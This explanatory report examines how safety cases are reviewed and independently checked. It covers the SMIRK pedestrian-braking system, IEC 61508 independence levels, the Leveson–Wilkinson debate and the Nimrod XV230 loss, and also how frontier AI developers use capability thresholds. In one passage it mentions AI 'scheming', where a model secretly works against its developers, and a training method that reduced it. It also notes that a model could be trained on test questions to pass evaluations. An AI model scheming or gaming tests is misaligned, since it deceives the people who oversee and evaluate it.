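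The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK began to brake in all 25, as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision. It did not brake in any of 13 further scenarios with spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. Two of the pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second (58 km/h).

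### Meeting a requirement and having the right one

Both collisions count as successes under SMIRK's system safety requirement, because the system began to brake when it should have and the requirement does not specify how much speed the car must lose. Tests can show whether a system meets its requirement, but judging whether the requirement is the right one depends on knowledge of roads, drivers and injuries.

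Several of SMIRK's other results raise the second question. With the safety cage on, the component missed 22% of pedestrians who were partly outside the camera's view. These pedestrians appeared in only 1,031 images, so they barely affected the average. The three human figures in the test images were a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. The component missed the road worker in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.13%. Both rates are below 7%, but a road safety specialist might well want a stricter limit for people who spend their working day on the road. Also, once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so a mistake in a single image could matter far more than a rate per image suggests.

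The metric can also mislead in the other direction. Most of the false detections that remained with the cage on were distant children whom the model had found but outlined badly, so braking for them would have been correct.

Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from a list of example requirements in AMLAS. They say they validated it for SMIRK with a feasibility analysis and then with the system tests. A feasibility analysis can show that a model is able to reach 93%, but not that 93% is enough. The system tests are better evidence, since a component that met the target led to braking in every encounter, but the main set had only 25 encounters, all in ideal conditions.

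A safety case that takes its requirements as given has this form:

1. If the requirements are right and the system meets them, the system is safe enough.
2. The system meets them.
3. So if the requirements are right, the system is safe enough.

More testing adds support for the second line, but the "if" in the third would remain even with a mathematical proof that the software meets its formal specification. SMIRK's safety case includes assumption A1.1, as AMLAS recommends, and supports it by referring to the hazard workshop. A reviewer who accepts the conclusion without the "if" also accepts that the workshop participants thought of everything important.

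### When a hazard is missing

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a system that met its requirement but still failed. At one site, an alarm sounded if the pressure fell in the water supply used for firefighting, and staff then made another supply available. When someone shut off the water by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding, so the site lost that supply without warning.

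Suppose the alarm's designers had written a safety case. Their requirement would have been that the alarm sounds whenever the pressure drops below a set level, and they could have tested this a thousand times without a failure. To conclude that staff would always know about a lost water supply, the argument would have had to assume that every loss lowers the pressure at the sensor. That assumption was false, because the designers had missed a way of losing the water. People could have died in a fire even though every test was sound, and no test against the requirement would have revealed the omission.

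SMIRK's requirements also cover only upright pedestrians, so the system could pass every test and still run over someone who has fallen in the road. Borg and colleagues state this limit, so a reviewer can object to it, but a hazard that nobody thought of does not appear in the document.

Bad requirements seem to be a common cause of accidents. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents in which control systems failed. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44% of them, changes after the system entered service in 20%, and design and implementation in 15%. The sample is small, and a specification can be inadequate for reasons other than a missing hazard. The analysis dates from 1995, though HSE maintained in *Out of control* (2003) that the findings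 were still valid. Still, the figures suggest that a reviewer who checks only whether a system meets its specification will miss a large share of the causes of failure.

### Why rely on domain experts

Hawkins and colleagues argue that training data are a poor substitute for written safety requirements, although machine learning developers sometimes hope to rely on the data to define what a model should do. Accidents are rare, so the data contain few of them. The data can also be unrepresentative in ways that matter to an expert. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney problems, where 93.6% of the training data came from men although doctors would use the model for both sexes. Its developers should have had an explicit requirement for balance, because a kidney specialist is far more likely to identify that need than developers are to discover it from the model.

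SMIRK provides some direct evidence that expert review helps. Reviewers who worked in automotive research each read the requirements alone, looking for different kinds of problem, then met to compare notes. Their inspection led to two new requirements, one that the component recognise pedestrians of any size and one that it recognise them whatever their appearance. Both seem obvious in hindsight, since some pedestrians are children and people wear different clothes.

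The same inspection shows the weakness of relying on experts. All the reviewers came from organisations that had taken part in the project. To estimate how many problems the reviewers had missed, the team used capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four appear on both lists, the simplest version of the method gives a total of 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. Together the two have found 14, so about six remain. But this calculation assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every problem is about equally easy to find. People from the same industry, working on the same project, are likely to miss some of the same problems. If they do, their lists will overlap more, and the estimate will be too low.

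Expert answers also depend on the method used to collect them. Hawkins and colleagues describe a study in which three retinal specialists labelled the images used to assess a model. When researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the three had agreed on through discussion, the same model's measured errors fell by 30%. A developer who had promised an error rate between the two results would have failed with the majority-vote labels and passed with the agreed ones.

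"Experts set the limit" is therefore weak support for assumption A1.1 on its own, though this doesn't make engineers or the public a better source of requirements for eye disease. A reviewer can assess the assumption much better if the argument also gives the experts' reasons, the hazards they considered and rejected, and the points on which they disagreed.

### What frontier AI developers use instead

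In most industries, engineers derive safety requirements from the obligations that regulations and standards impose. Even where the law does not require a safety case, standards bodies and trade organisations publish good practice. Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI has no such source of requirements yet, and that this is one of the biggest obstacles to writing safety cases for it.

Developers and researchers disagree from the first step, which is deciding which hazards to include. Clymer and colleagues counted only catastrophes, while Buhl and colleagues counted a broader range of hazards. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when someone can foresee enough deaths, and who decides.

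Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, give a technical reason for the difficulty. Traditional safety cases compare a system with a fixed specification, but developers train large AI models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what the models can do. This explains only part of the difficulty, because nobody programmed SMIRK's neural network line by line either, and its developers could still write requirements for it. They knew it would look for one pedestrian on one kind of road, whereas a general-purpose model has no single setting. Biosecurity experts can describe what it must never help a user do, and hospital doctors can describe what it must do on a ward, but no group of experts covers everything people will use it for.

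Developers mostly fill the gap with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, at which the company must add particular safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels. Feakins and colleagues compare them to the safety integrity levels that engineers use for industrial control systems. Engineers start with a risk assessment, which determines the level they need and therefore how much they must reduce the risk. Industry standards generally define these levels, whereas the AI companies adopted theirs under voluntary commitments.

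Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for being used as a proxy for risk without measuring it. A threshold describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on who wants to misuse it, what else those people have access to, and how well the rest of society can defend itself. Two models with the same test scores could therefore pose very different risks. Thresholds also make it harder to decide how strong a safeguard has to be, because they don't include an acceptable probability of harm. Feakins and colleagues mention a training method that cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may accept the remainder as residual risk, but nobody can tell whether it is low enough without an agreed target.

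Their example of residual risk analysis has the same gap. In it, a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove all the relevant information from the training data, so it trains the model on human feedback, then adds a further safeguard because that training is imperfect. The steps are in a sensible order, but the example does not specify a level of risk at which the developer may stop adding safeguards.

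Many companies also argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds over some baseline. This has a precedent in European transport, where a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. AI developers, however, use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. Ziosi and colleagues warn that if each new model only has to be about as safe as the last one or a rival's, the total risk can keep rising without any single release looking unacceptable.

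Developers can test for capability thresholds before release, when there is no accident record to learn from, and a company that publishes a threshold in advance cannot quietly choose its limit after seeing the results. Researchers have also proposed deriving thresholds from explicit scenarios and risk estimates, which would bring them closer to the aviation and nuclear targets. Until developers do this, a safety case that rests on a threshold supports only the conclusion that the model is safe enough if the threshold is in the right place. The company that wants to release a frontier model usually sets that threshold itself, whereas the corresponding condition for SMIRK came from a workshop of several organisations and from earlier published research. A reviewer can compare the test scores with the threshold, but would need the scenarios and risk estimates behind the threshold to judge whether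 it is in the right place.

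## What counts as an independent check

An independent check is one that a reviewer can carry out without relying on the word of the safety case's authors or their experts. An activity qualifies if it would probably expose a mistake or a lie by the authors. Measuring the flow from an infusion pump would expose a false claim about its maximum rate, while a second reading of the manufacturer's test report might not.

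Reviewers do several things that feel like checking but fail this test. For example, a reviewer may finish a well-written safety case convinced that the pump is safe, but that conviction depends on the authors' skill as well as on the pump, and people who believe their own mistakes can be very persuasive. Testing the logic is an independent check, because anyone can, without trusting the authors, look for a way the top claim could be false while all the subclaims are true.

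Tracing a claim to a document is also a weaker check than it looks, because it only shows whether the documents agree with each other. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an industry guide to assessing automatic safety systems in process plants such as chemical works, recommends a clear trail from each hazard to the written requirements. Following such a trail can expose inconsistencies, as it does with SMIRK, the simulated braking system whose test allowed three times as many failures as its requirement. But if the hazard analysis was wrong and engineers copied it into every later document, the trail would not reveal the error.

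A reviewer's agreement with an expert adds little unless the reviewer knows enough to have noticed a mistake. Suppose a pharmacist sets a pump's limit at 10 millilitres an hour. Even a knowledgeable reviewer who reads the pharmacist's reasons already knows the answer when judging them. It would be a much better test if the reviewer worked out a limit before seeing the pharmacist's.

### Kinds of check

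The following kinds of check run from strongest to weakest, with examples for the invented pump.

| Kind of check | Example | What the reviewer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute or re-prove | Calculate from the test counts how easily a bad clamp could have passed | The counts |
| Rerun the test | Buy new pumps and open their doors 20,000 times | That these pumps match the ones on the ward |
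| Inspect original records | Read the log of every door opening | That the log is genuine and complete |
| Form a separate expert opinion | Ask another pharmacist to list the overdose hazards | The second pharmacist's knowledge |
| Accept a statement on trust | Read that qualified staff tested the clamp | The statement itself |

Reviewers simply accept many of the statements in any large safety case, which is not really a check. The kinds of check are ordered by how much trust each needs, not by how much it reveals about safety. Recalculating a figure can settle whether it follows from the test counts, but it would not have revealed the double-strength bags of painkiller, which a second pharmacist might have thought of.

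Safety engineers distinguish four kinds of check, and these also become less certain as the question gets broader. In the 61508 Association's account, verification confirms that a single item, such as a component or a document, was produced correctly. Validation shows that the finished system meets its specified requirements. An audit establishes whether people follow the safety procedures, but does not judge whether the system is safe. An assessment does judge this, and also considers whether the requirements themselves are complete and sufficient. It relies more on the assessor's awareness and technical competence.

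*What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), by Britain's Independent Safety Assurance Working Group, defines assessment as "the formation of a judgement" by someone separate from the system's designers, developers and operators. In *SCAV'18*, a report on a workshop about autonomous vehicles, Gleirscher, Kugele and Linker (2018) observe that safety cases typically represent the "judgments of expert committees". An independent assessment may therefore include many strong checks, but its overall conclusion is the assessor's opinion of the committee's opinion.

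### Four senses of independence

A reviewer can be independent in four ways. An organisationally independent reviewer is outside the authors' chain of command, and a financially independent one has no financial stake in the result. A reviewer with independent access chooses what to look at instead of seeing only what the authors select. A reviewer with an independent method reaches an answer without repeating the authors' assumptions.

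The draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), the European standard for railway signalling electronics, defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a similar test for people who challenge safety decisions inside nuclear companies. According to ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), they should have no line management responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the ideas or decisions.

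Reviewers often have one kind of independence without the others:

- A consultancy that the pump's manufacturer pays is a separate organisation, but it may want the manufacturer's next contract.
- A university researcher with a public grant has no stake in the pump, but may see only the published report.
- The manufacturer's own auditor can open every file, but works for the company that wants to sell the pump.
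- An outside laboratory that follows the manufacturer's test procedure has its own staff and instruments, but repeats any mistake in the procedure.

SMIRK's requirements reviewers were another mixture, with some independence of method because they first worked separately, but no organisational independence from the project.

Nuclear companies try to compensate for their internal reviewers' lack of organisational independence. ONR expects these reviewers to have direct access to the board through the most senior nuclear safety director, and the authority to advise managers to halt work. It also suggests that managers reply formally to any letter of safety concern and record their reasons for not acting if they decide not to. ONR separates challenge from advice because an adviser may be responsible for the activity in question. An engineer who helped choose the pump's clamp can give excellent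 advice about it, but should not be the one to challenge the choice.

An assessor's access can also be narrower in practice than a standard allows. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has a part that gives assessors access to everyone involved and to all relevant information and equipment, published alongside the definitions in IEC (1997). But in the process that the 61508 Association suggests, the project team appoints a contact who identifies and collates the evidence for each item on the assessor's checklist. This saves time, but the assessor may mostly see what the team has chosen. An assessor can reduce the problem by also picking some records at random and interviewing people the contact did not suggest.

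### How standards grade the assessor

IEC 61508 recommends more separation between assessors and developers as the possible harm increases. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment and takes no part in that phase of it. An independent department is separate from the departments doing the work, and an independent organisation also has separate management and other resources. IEC (1997) gives these minimum levels:

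| Typical consequence of failure | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

Where there are two options, the stricter one suits designs that are new, complex or unlike anything the developers have built before. A company may choose less independence than the table recommends, but should record its reasons.

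This table applies to most of a system's life. For the phase when engineers design and build the electronics and software, IEC uses the same scale but ties it to the four safety integrity levels, which reflect how much engineers must reduce the risk. The 2010 edition kept this grading, as the table reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), American guidance for electronic mining equipment, also bases the degree of independence on the integrity level.

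EN 50129, one of several standards that together form the railway counterpart of IEC 61508, also uses integrity levels. It doesn't specify who does most of the work, as long as the roles stay independent. According to Railway News' *Europe's EN 50129*, these roles include a designer, a verifier, a validator and a safety assessor. ONR asks nuclear companies for a "graded approach", with more independent challenge for activities that matter more to nuclear safety, but it has no table of this kind. Their licences also require a nuclear safety committee, and at least one member who is independent of the company's operations must attend every meeting.

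IEC allows a company's own specialists to count as an "independent organisation" if their unit has separate management and resources. Its definitions do not mention who pays the assessor, and even a separate organisation could share the developer's assumptions. The grading therefore deals mainly with organisational independence. Such independence makes it less likely that a manager can pressure the assessor, but the assessment is still a judgement rather than a recalculation.

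IEC 61508's scale of independence is a useful comparison, although the standard does not bind frontier AI developers. For a system whose failure could kill very many people, the standard recommends against relying on an independent person or even an independent department. The technology's novelty would also favour more separation. OpenAI's rules for training runs assign the dissenting report to another member of staff, who would meet the standard's highest level only if they belonged to a unit with its own management and resources.

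### Hard cases

Suppose two pharmacists who trained at the same school both approve the pump's hazard list, and each would normally miss one hazard in five. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If their training left both of them blind to the same one hazard in ten, and the rest of their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss the same hazard about 11% of the time, even though each would still miss one in five overall.

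Engineers know this problem from equipment. Two failures A and B are dependent, in IEC's definition, when

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B).

The two pharmacists gave separate opinions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The usual remedy is diversity, which CENELEC defines as different ways of achieving the same objective. For the hazard list, this could mean asking a nurse as well as a pharmacist, or searching records of accidents with other pumps.

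A reviewer who reruns a test on the developer's own test set independently checks only whether the reported scores are correct. SMIRK's developers published their code and data, so a reviewer could do this for their system. The rerun would not establish how well the system recognises pedestrians in general, because the test images contain only three human figures. To test that, the reviewer would need new images chosen without the developers' help. New tests are even more valuable when a model's training data are secret, because the developer might have trained the model on the old test questions or adjusted it until it passed.

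A reviewer might also read the clamp's original test log but have no permission to quote it. Reading the log is a check for that reviewer, but everyone else is relying on the reviewer's word instead of the manufacturer's. That may be an improvement, but only if the reviewer is honest and competent, so organisational and financial independence matter much more here than they do for a published calculation that readers can repeat. If a competitor of the manufacturer points out an arithmetic error in such a calculation, readers can confirm it without trusting the competitor.

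A hazard list is harder to check, because no check can show that it is complete. A reviewer can show that it is incomplete by finding one missing hazard, but a reviewer who finds none may have searched poorly. The 61508 Association warns that the most serious failures to comply tend to lie in areas that nobody addressed, and that people working outside their experience are often unaware of what they don't know. Assessors therefore need broad enough knowledge to notice what is missing, which a checklist based on the developer's own documents won't give them.

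### What a second opinion is worth

The pump's safety case relied on judgements about whether the hazard list was complete, whether the evidence was relevant and sufficient, and whether the residual risk was acceptable. A reviewer can check part of each of these judgements.

| Judgement | Open to a strong check | Left to a second opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hazard list | Whether the list includes every hazard in published accident records | Whether it omits anything else important |
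| Relevant evidence | Whether the tested pumps and the ward's pumps have the same parts and software | Whether the remaining differences matter |
| Sufficient evidence | How likely a bad clamp was to pass the test | How small that likelihood should be |
| Acceptable residual risk | How many clamp failures to expect each year | Whether the benefits justify them |

Reviewers can sometimes turn a judgement about relevance into a test. If they doubt that results from new clamps apply to clamps that have been on a ward for three years, they can test some old ones. This leaves them less to judge, though they still have to decide whether other differences matter, such as how roughly nurses handle the doors.

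Whether there is enough evidence is the easiest part to check by calculation. Suppose a reviewer wants a test that a clamp has at most a 5% chance of passing if it fails more than once in 10,000 openings. If the test allows one failure, it needs about 47,000 openings, more than twice as many as the manufacturer tested. Anyone can repeat this calculation, which assumes that failures are random and unrelated. But the 5% limit is a choice, and an expert could choose 1% instead without making a mathematical error.

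A second opinion on the hazard list can provide evidence. Suppose a reviewer initially puts the chance that the list lacks an important hazard at 10%. If a second expert who would notice such a gap four times in five looks for one and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If this expert shares the first one's blind spots, as the two pharmacists did, it falls only to about 6%. Reviewers rarely know how often an expert misses things, so they can't treat these figures as measurements. Gleirscher and colleagues similarly warn that relying solely on experts' estimates of parameters in vehicle models can drastically reduce confidence in the results.

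A second opinion is often most useful when it disagrees with the first, because disagreement gives the reviewer something more definite to check than agreement does. If a second pharmacist mentions double-strength bags, the reviewer can look for them in the hospital's storeroom without having to decide which pharmacist is the better expert.

Two clinicians may agree on how many patients the clamp will injure and still disagree about whether better pain relief justifies those injuries. Neither has necessarily made a mistake, and clinical training does not make their values more authoritative than a patient's. A second opinion about acceptable risk can therefore show that the manufacturer considered only one point of view, but it can't confirm that the hospital should accept the injuries.

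## The objection that reviewers cannot check the judgements

A second opinion can support part of each judgement in a safety case, but it never settles the whole of it. Critics can turn this into an argument against relying on safety cases:

1. A safety case succeeds by persuading its reviewers.
2. Its conclusion depends on judgements about hazards, evidence and acceptable risk.
3. Reviewers cannot check these judgements independently.
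4. Nothing else in the process reliably corrects them.
5. So a reviewer's acceptance gives little independent assurance that the system is safe.

The argument combines points that several critics have made separately. Many of these points come from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Many people then wanted American regulators to adopt safety cases. Leveson argued against this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her reasons in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Peter Wilkinson wrote a detailed reply in a review of the 2011 paper. He was defending a system he had helped to build, having regulated North Sea oil platforms for ten years and then helped to design Australia's offshore regulator.

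How much a reviewer's acceptance should raise confidence in a system depends on how often the reviewer rejects unsafe ones. Suppose that nine in ten of the systems that reach a reviewer are safe enough, and that the reviewer accepts all of those. If the reviewer also rejects nine in ten of the unsafe systems, an accepted system has a 99% chance of being safe enough. If the reviewer rejects only one unsafe system in ten, the chance is 91%, barely above the 90% before the review. The objection is, in effect, that real reviewers are closer to the second kind.

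Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that critics of a long safety argument are almost always right about its holes, yet many of the systems turn out to be acceptably safe. Holes in the argument therefore do not prove that a system is dangerous.

### Success by persuasion

Leveson suspects that when regulators cannot follow an analysis, they accept an argument because it sounds good. Presentation can also help persuade them. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, complained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that consultants padded British military safety cases to justify their invoices and give the reports a "thud factor". He had seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and warned that putting "the system is safe" at the top of a diagram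 encourages people to work backwards from that answer. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* repeats a similar warning from Tim Kelly, who helped develop the notation's methods at York, that complex, coloured diagrams easily dazzle people.

Defenders can reply that persuading a regulator is only one purpose of a safety case. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, thought an operator should use one to show itself that its activities are safe. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. In some companies, writing the safety case was the first time anyone had thought about the operation in such a structured way. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021)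 also suggests that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their own systems better. If so, automating the work could remove much of the benefit.

This reply shows that safety cases can be worth writing, but it gives the reviewer little help. The benefit arises before the reviewer sees the document, and only if the right people wrote it. When Cullen later investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". A reviewer may be unable to tell from the finished text whether the operator's engineers spent a year thinking about their hazards or paid someone else to describe them.

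### The judgements inside rules

Nobody in this debate seriously disputes that safety cases depend on judgement. Even the numbers in them often depend on it. Leveson described an air traffic control standard that agencies and experts from both sides of the Atlantic had written together and many people had vetted. Its supporting analysis was "dangerously incomplete", and Leveson's team easily found important cases that the experts had missed. In her view, the experts had also invented probabilities, especially for human behaviour. They had used fault trees and event trees, which trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident, and had assumed that only failed components cause accidents.

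The disagreement is about whether prescriptive regulation avoids the problem. Leveson prefers rules based on past accidents, or standards such as the US military's MIL-STD-882, which requires developers to do particular tasks, including hazard analysis. In another message to the list, she argued that a company following a required process avoids this bias because it cannot choose what information to give the regulator.

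Wilkinson answers that prescriptive rules imply that whoever follows them will be safe, and that this claim is as hard to justify as a safety case. Tracy White, another engineer on the mailing list, had met many people from prescriptive backgrounds who wrote safety cases of the form "it's safe because we did x, y and z" without explaining why those measures were right or sufficient for their project. On this view, a rule contains the same judgements about hazards and acceptable risk as a safety case, but the people who follow it never see them.

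The reply is right that rules contain judgements, but it leaves out an advantage of making them in advance. A rule writer makes a judgement once for many systems and has time to consult. Years of accidents and near misses then test that judgement. A reviewer of a new safety case, however, may have to assess an argument nobody has used before.

That advantage depends on systems resembling each other. Leveson's best example of safety without safety cases is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. Wilkinson objects that the navy alone runs a few classes of submarine, whereas many companies run offshore installations, which range from drilling rigs to floating production vessels. Even two platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. He believes rules could never have kept up with the offshore industry's technology. Rules would have even more trouble keeping up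 with frontier AI.

Requiring a task can also leave the hardest judgement still to be made. MIL-STD-882 can require engineers to carry out a hazard analysis, but someone still has to decide whether they found every important hazard. Leveson is probably right that a fixed process makes it harder for a company to leave out an inconvenient test, but the company can still do the required test badly.

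Leveson had another reason to distrust the alternative. After the 2011 paper, government employees, company lawyers and engineers began calling her, and she came to think that some American companies wanted to use safety cases to get around existing procedures. Most of these companies were in industries with a poor safety culture. Wilkinson, by contrast, recalled that complying with the British offshore regime was neither cheap nor easy, and that the regime came from the careful Piper Alpha inquiry, not from a political push for deregulation. Both accounts can be true, because a requirement that a strict regulator enforces after a disaster may become a loophole under a weak one.

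Regulators can also combine the two approaches, as Britain did on Cullen's recommendation after Piper Alpha. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, adds that English law specifies in detail what a safety case for an offshore installation must contain. A reviewer can check for those contents as easily as for compliance with any other rule.

### Whether reviewers can do the checking

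A company may choose its own form of argument, so Leveson thinks its regulator has to be ready to evaluate any method of analysis an engineer might use. She doubts that many people could do this well, and includes herself. She once asked a European regulator about his reliance on probabilistic risk assessment, which combines estimated failure rates into an overall probability of an accident. He said he couldn't regulate without it, because the systems in his industry had become too complex for regulators to understand in detail. When she asked how he could then know whether the results were even reasonable, he had no answer.

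One informal conversation is weak evidence about regulators in general, but it illustrates a real difficulty. A reviewer can repeat all the arithmetic in such an assessment without understanding the system, but needs to understand how the system works to notice that the engineers left out a way it could fail.

Leveson reports that Norway's petroleum regulator had about 100 people, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, checking compliance at 105 offshore installations. Britain had about as many inspectors as rigs. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. It would have needed more than 3,300 to match Norway's ratio, though this comparison assumes installations in the two countries take the same amount of work. She therefore expected an American safety case regime to decay until it had no adequate oversight.

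Wilkinson's main complaint is that Leveson paid too little attention to the regulator, whose challenge he regards as essential to the method. He thought the quality, status and pay of regulators had been somewhat higher in Britain and Australia than in the United States. He and Leveson agree that safety cases need well-staffed and expert regulators, but differ over whether a country considering the method can count on having them. Without such regulators, reviewers cannot check the judgements in practice, even where a check is possible in principle.

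Secrecy is the remaining obstacle. Leveson argues that most design details of an aircraft are proprietary, so safety cases could not be open to the public or to any independent evaluation. The claim about independent evaluation goes too far, because a regulator can have legal powers to see confidential designs, and an outside assessor can sign a non-disclosure agreement. The point about the public is right, but it applies equally to prescriptive regulation, since people who cannot see a design cannot confirm that it follows the rules either.

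Reviewers of different safety cases may be answering different questions. Ladkin collected several definitions of a safety case from British and European law, guidance and standards. The 2003 version of the railway standard EN 50129 defined it as the documented demonstration that a product meets its specified safety requirements. The Ministry of Defence definition requires a case that the system is safe. A reviewer could therefore accept a railway safety case without deciding whether the requirements were right, while a reviewer of a military one would have to decide. A reader who knows only that a reviewer accepted a case does not know whether the reviewer judged the system safe or judged only that it met its requirements.

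Habli and colleagues cite Wassyng and others (2010), who favour detailed compliance standards for each field, along with stronger review and inspection of the kind that civil engineers use. Such standards would make reviewers' conclusions easier to check by giving all reviewers the same criteria, but the judgement would move to the committee that writes the standard.

### Bias among authors and reviewers

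Leveson's best-known objection concerns confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to collect reasons why it is. Their reviewers then read a one-sided argument, and Leveson thinks they have the same bias. She blamed it for errors in most of the published safety cases she had seen, but gave no count in her summary.

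Ladkin thinks this misuses the term. He says it originally meant that people believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world accordingly, and believe it more strongly for that reason alone. In another message in the same discussion, he asked why the engineers who review civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem.

But Ladkin concedes most of the objection's main points. He imagines a reviewer with hundreds of pages arguing that a system is acceptably safe, half of them too mathematical for the reviewer to understand. Believing the conclusion then seems "close to a matter of faith". He also accepts that people are biased if they believe a safety case because it is long and because honest, dedicated people worked hard on it, though he would use a different term for this bias.

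Wilkinson considers Leveson's points about bias important, and says they are why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York, argued that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. In the same mailing-list discussion, Squair (2014) compared a safety case to a scientific hypothesis, which others should test with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. He would have had more faith in an argument about why the system might be unsafe. A second team's countercase follows the same idea.

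Leveson doubts that any amount of review is enough when the underlying methods of analysis are inadequate. In her air traffic example, many experts had vetted the standard but missed gaps in it. However, her own team found the gaps easily once it looked, which counts against her pessimism. The earlier experts may have relied on the same assumption that only failed components cause accidents, but her team did not. If so, the review failed because the reviewers lacked an independent method, and a reviewer with a different method corrected it.

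### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is Haddon-Cave's official report on the loss. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary.

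Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and leaked into a compartment, the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. There it touched a duct carrying hot air from the engines at about 400 degrees. According to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. The valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it both worked as designed.

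The danger had built up in three stages. The manufacturer fitted the hot duct in about 1969, added a supplementary air conditioning system that used the same hot air in about 1979, and made the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. In September 2002, new regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, partly to find catastrophic hazards like this before they caused an accident.

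Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and the customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave later said that BAE Systems had charged several hundred thousand pounds, and that none of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had taken part.

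BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the misleading impression that it had finished the job, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. For many of the remaining hazards, its reports only recommended further work.

Neither of the other organisations caught this. The project team gave the task to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, did not read the reports carefully, and did not properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. It then classified H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. All three organisations assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because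 it had been flying for 30 years.

Many of the errors were factual. The first two columns of the table below follow the Military Aviation Authority's account, and the third lists a check that could have exposed each error.

| Claim in the safety case | What was true | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither | Look in the bay |
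| Crews used the hot duct only to start the engines | They used it routinely throughout flights | Ask a crew |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in some areas | Inspect an aircraft |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988 | Read the maintenance records |

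At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would take 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. Even if the authors meant the rate for each coupling, anyone comparing it with the maintenance records would have had good reason to ask how they arrived at it.

The hazard analysis also missed the overflow. The valve was just in front of the bay, and people who worked on Nimrods already knew from experience that it could release fuel during refuelling and that the fuel could re-enter the fuselage further back. In November 2004, while the project team was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

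Nimrod therefore gives only limited support to the claim that reviewers cannot check the judgements. To find most of the errors, a reviewer needed time and access to an aircraft, its crew and its records. A careful reader could have discovered from the reports alone that H73 was still open. Deciding whether a known fire risk was "Tolerable" did require judgement, but the project team based its decision on false facts.

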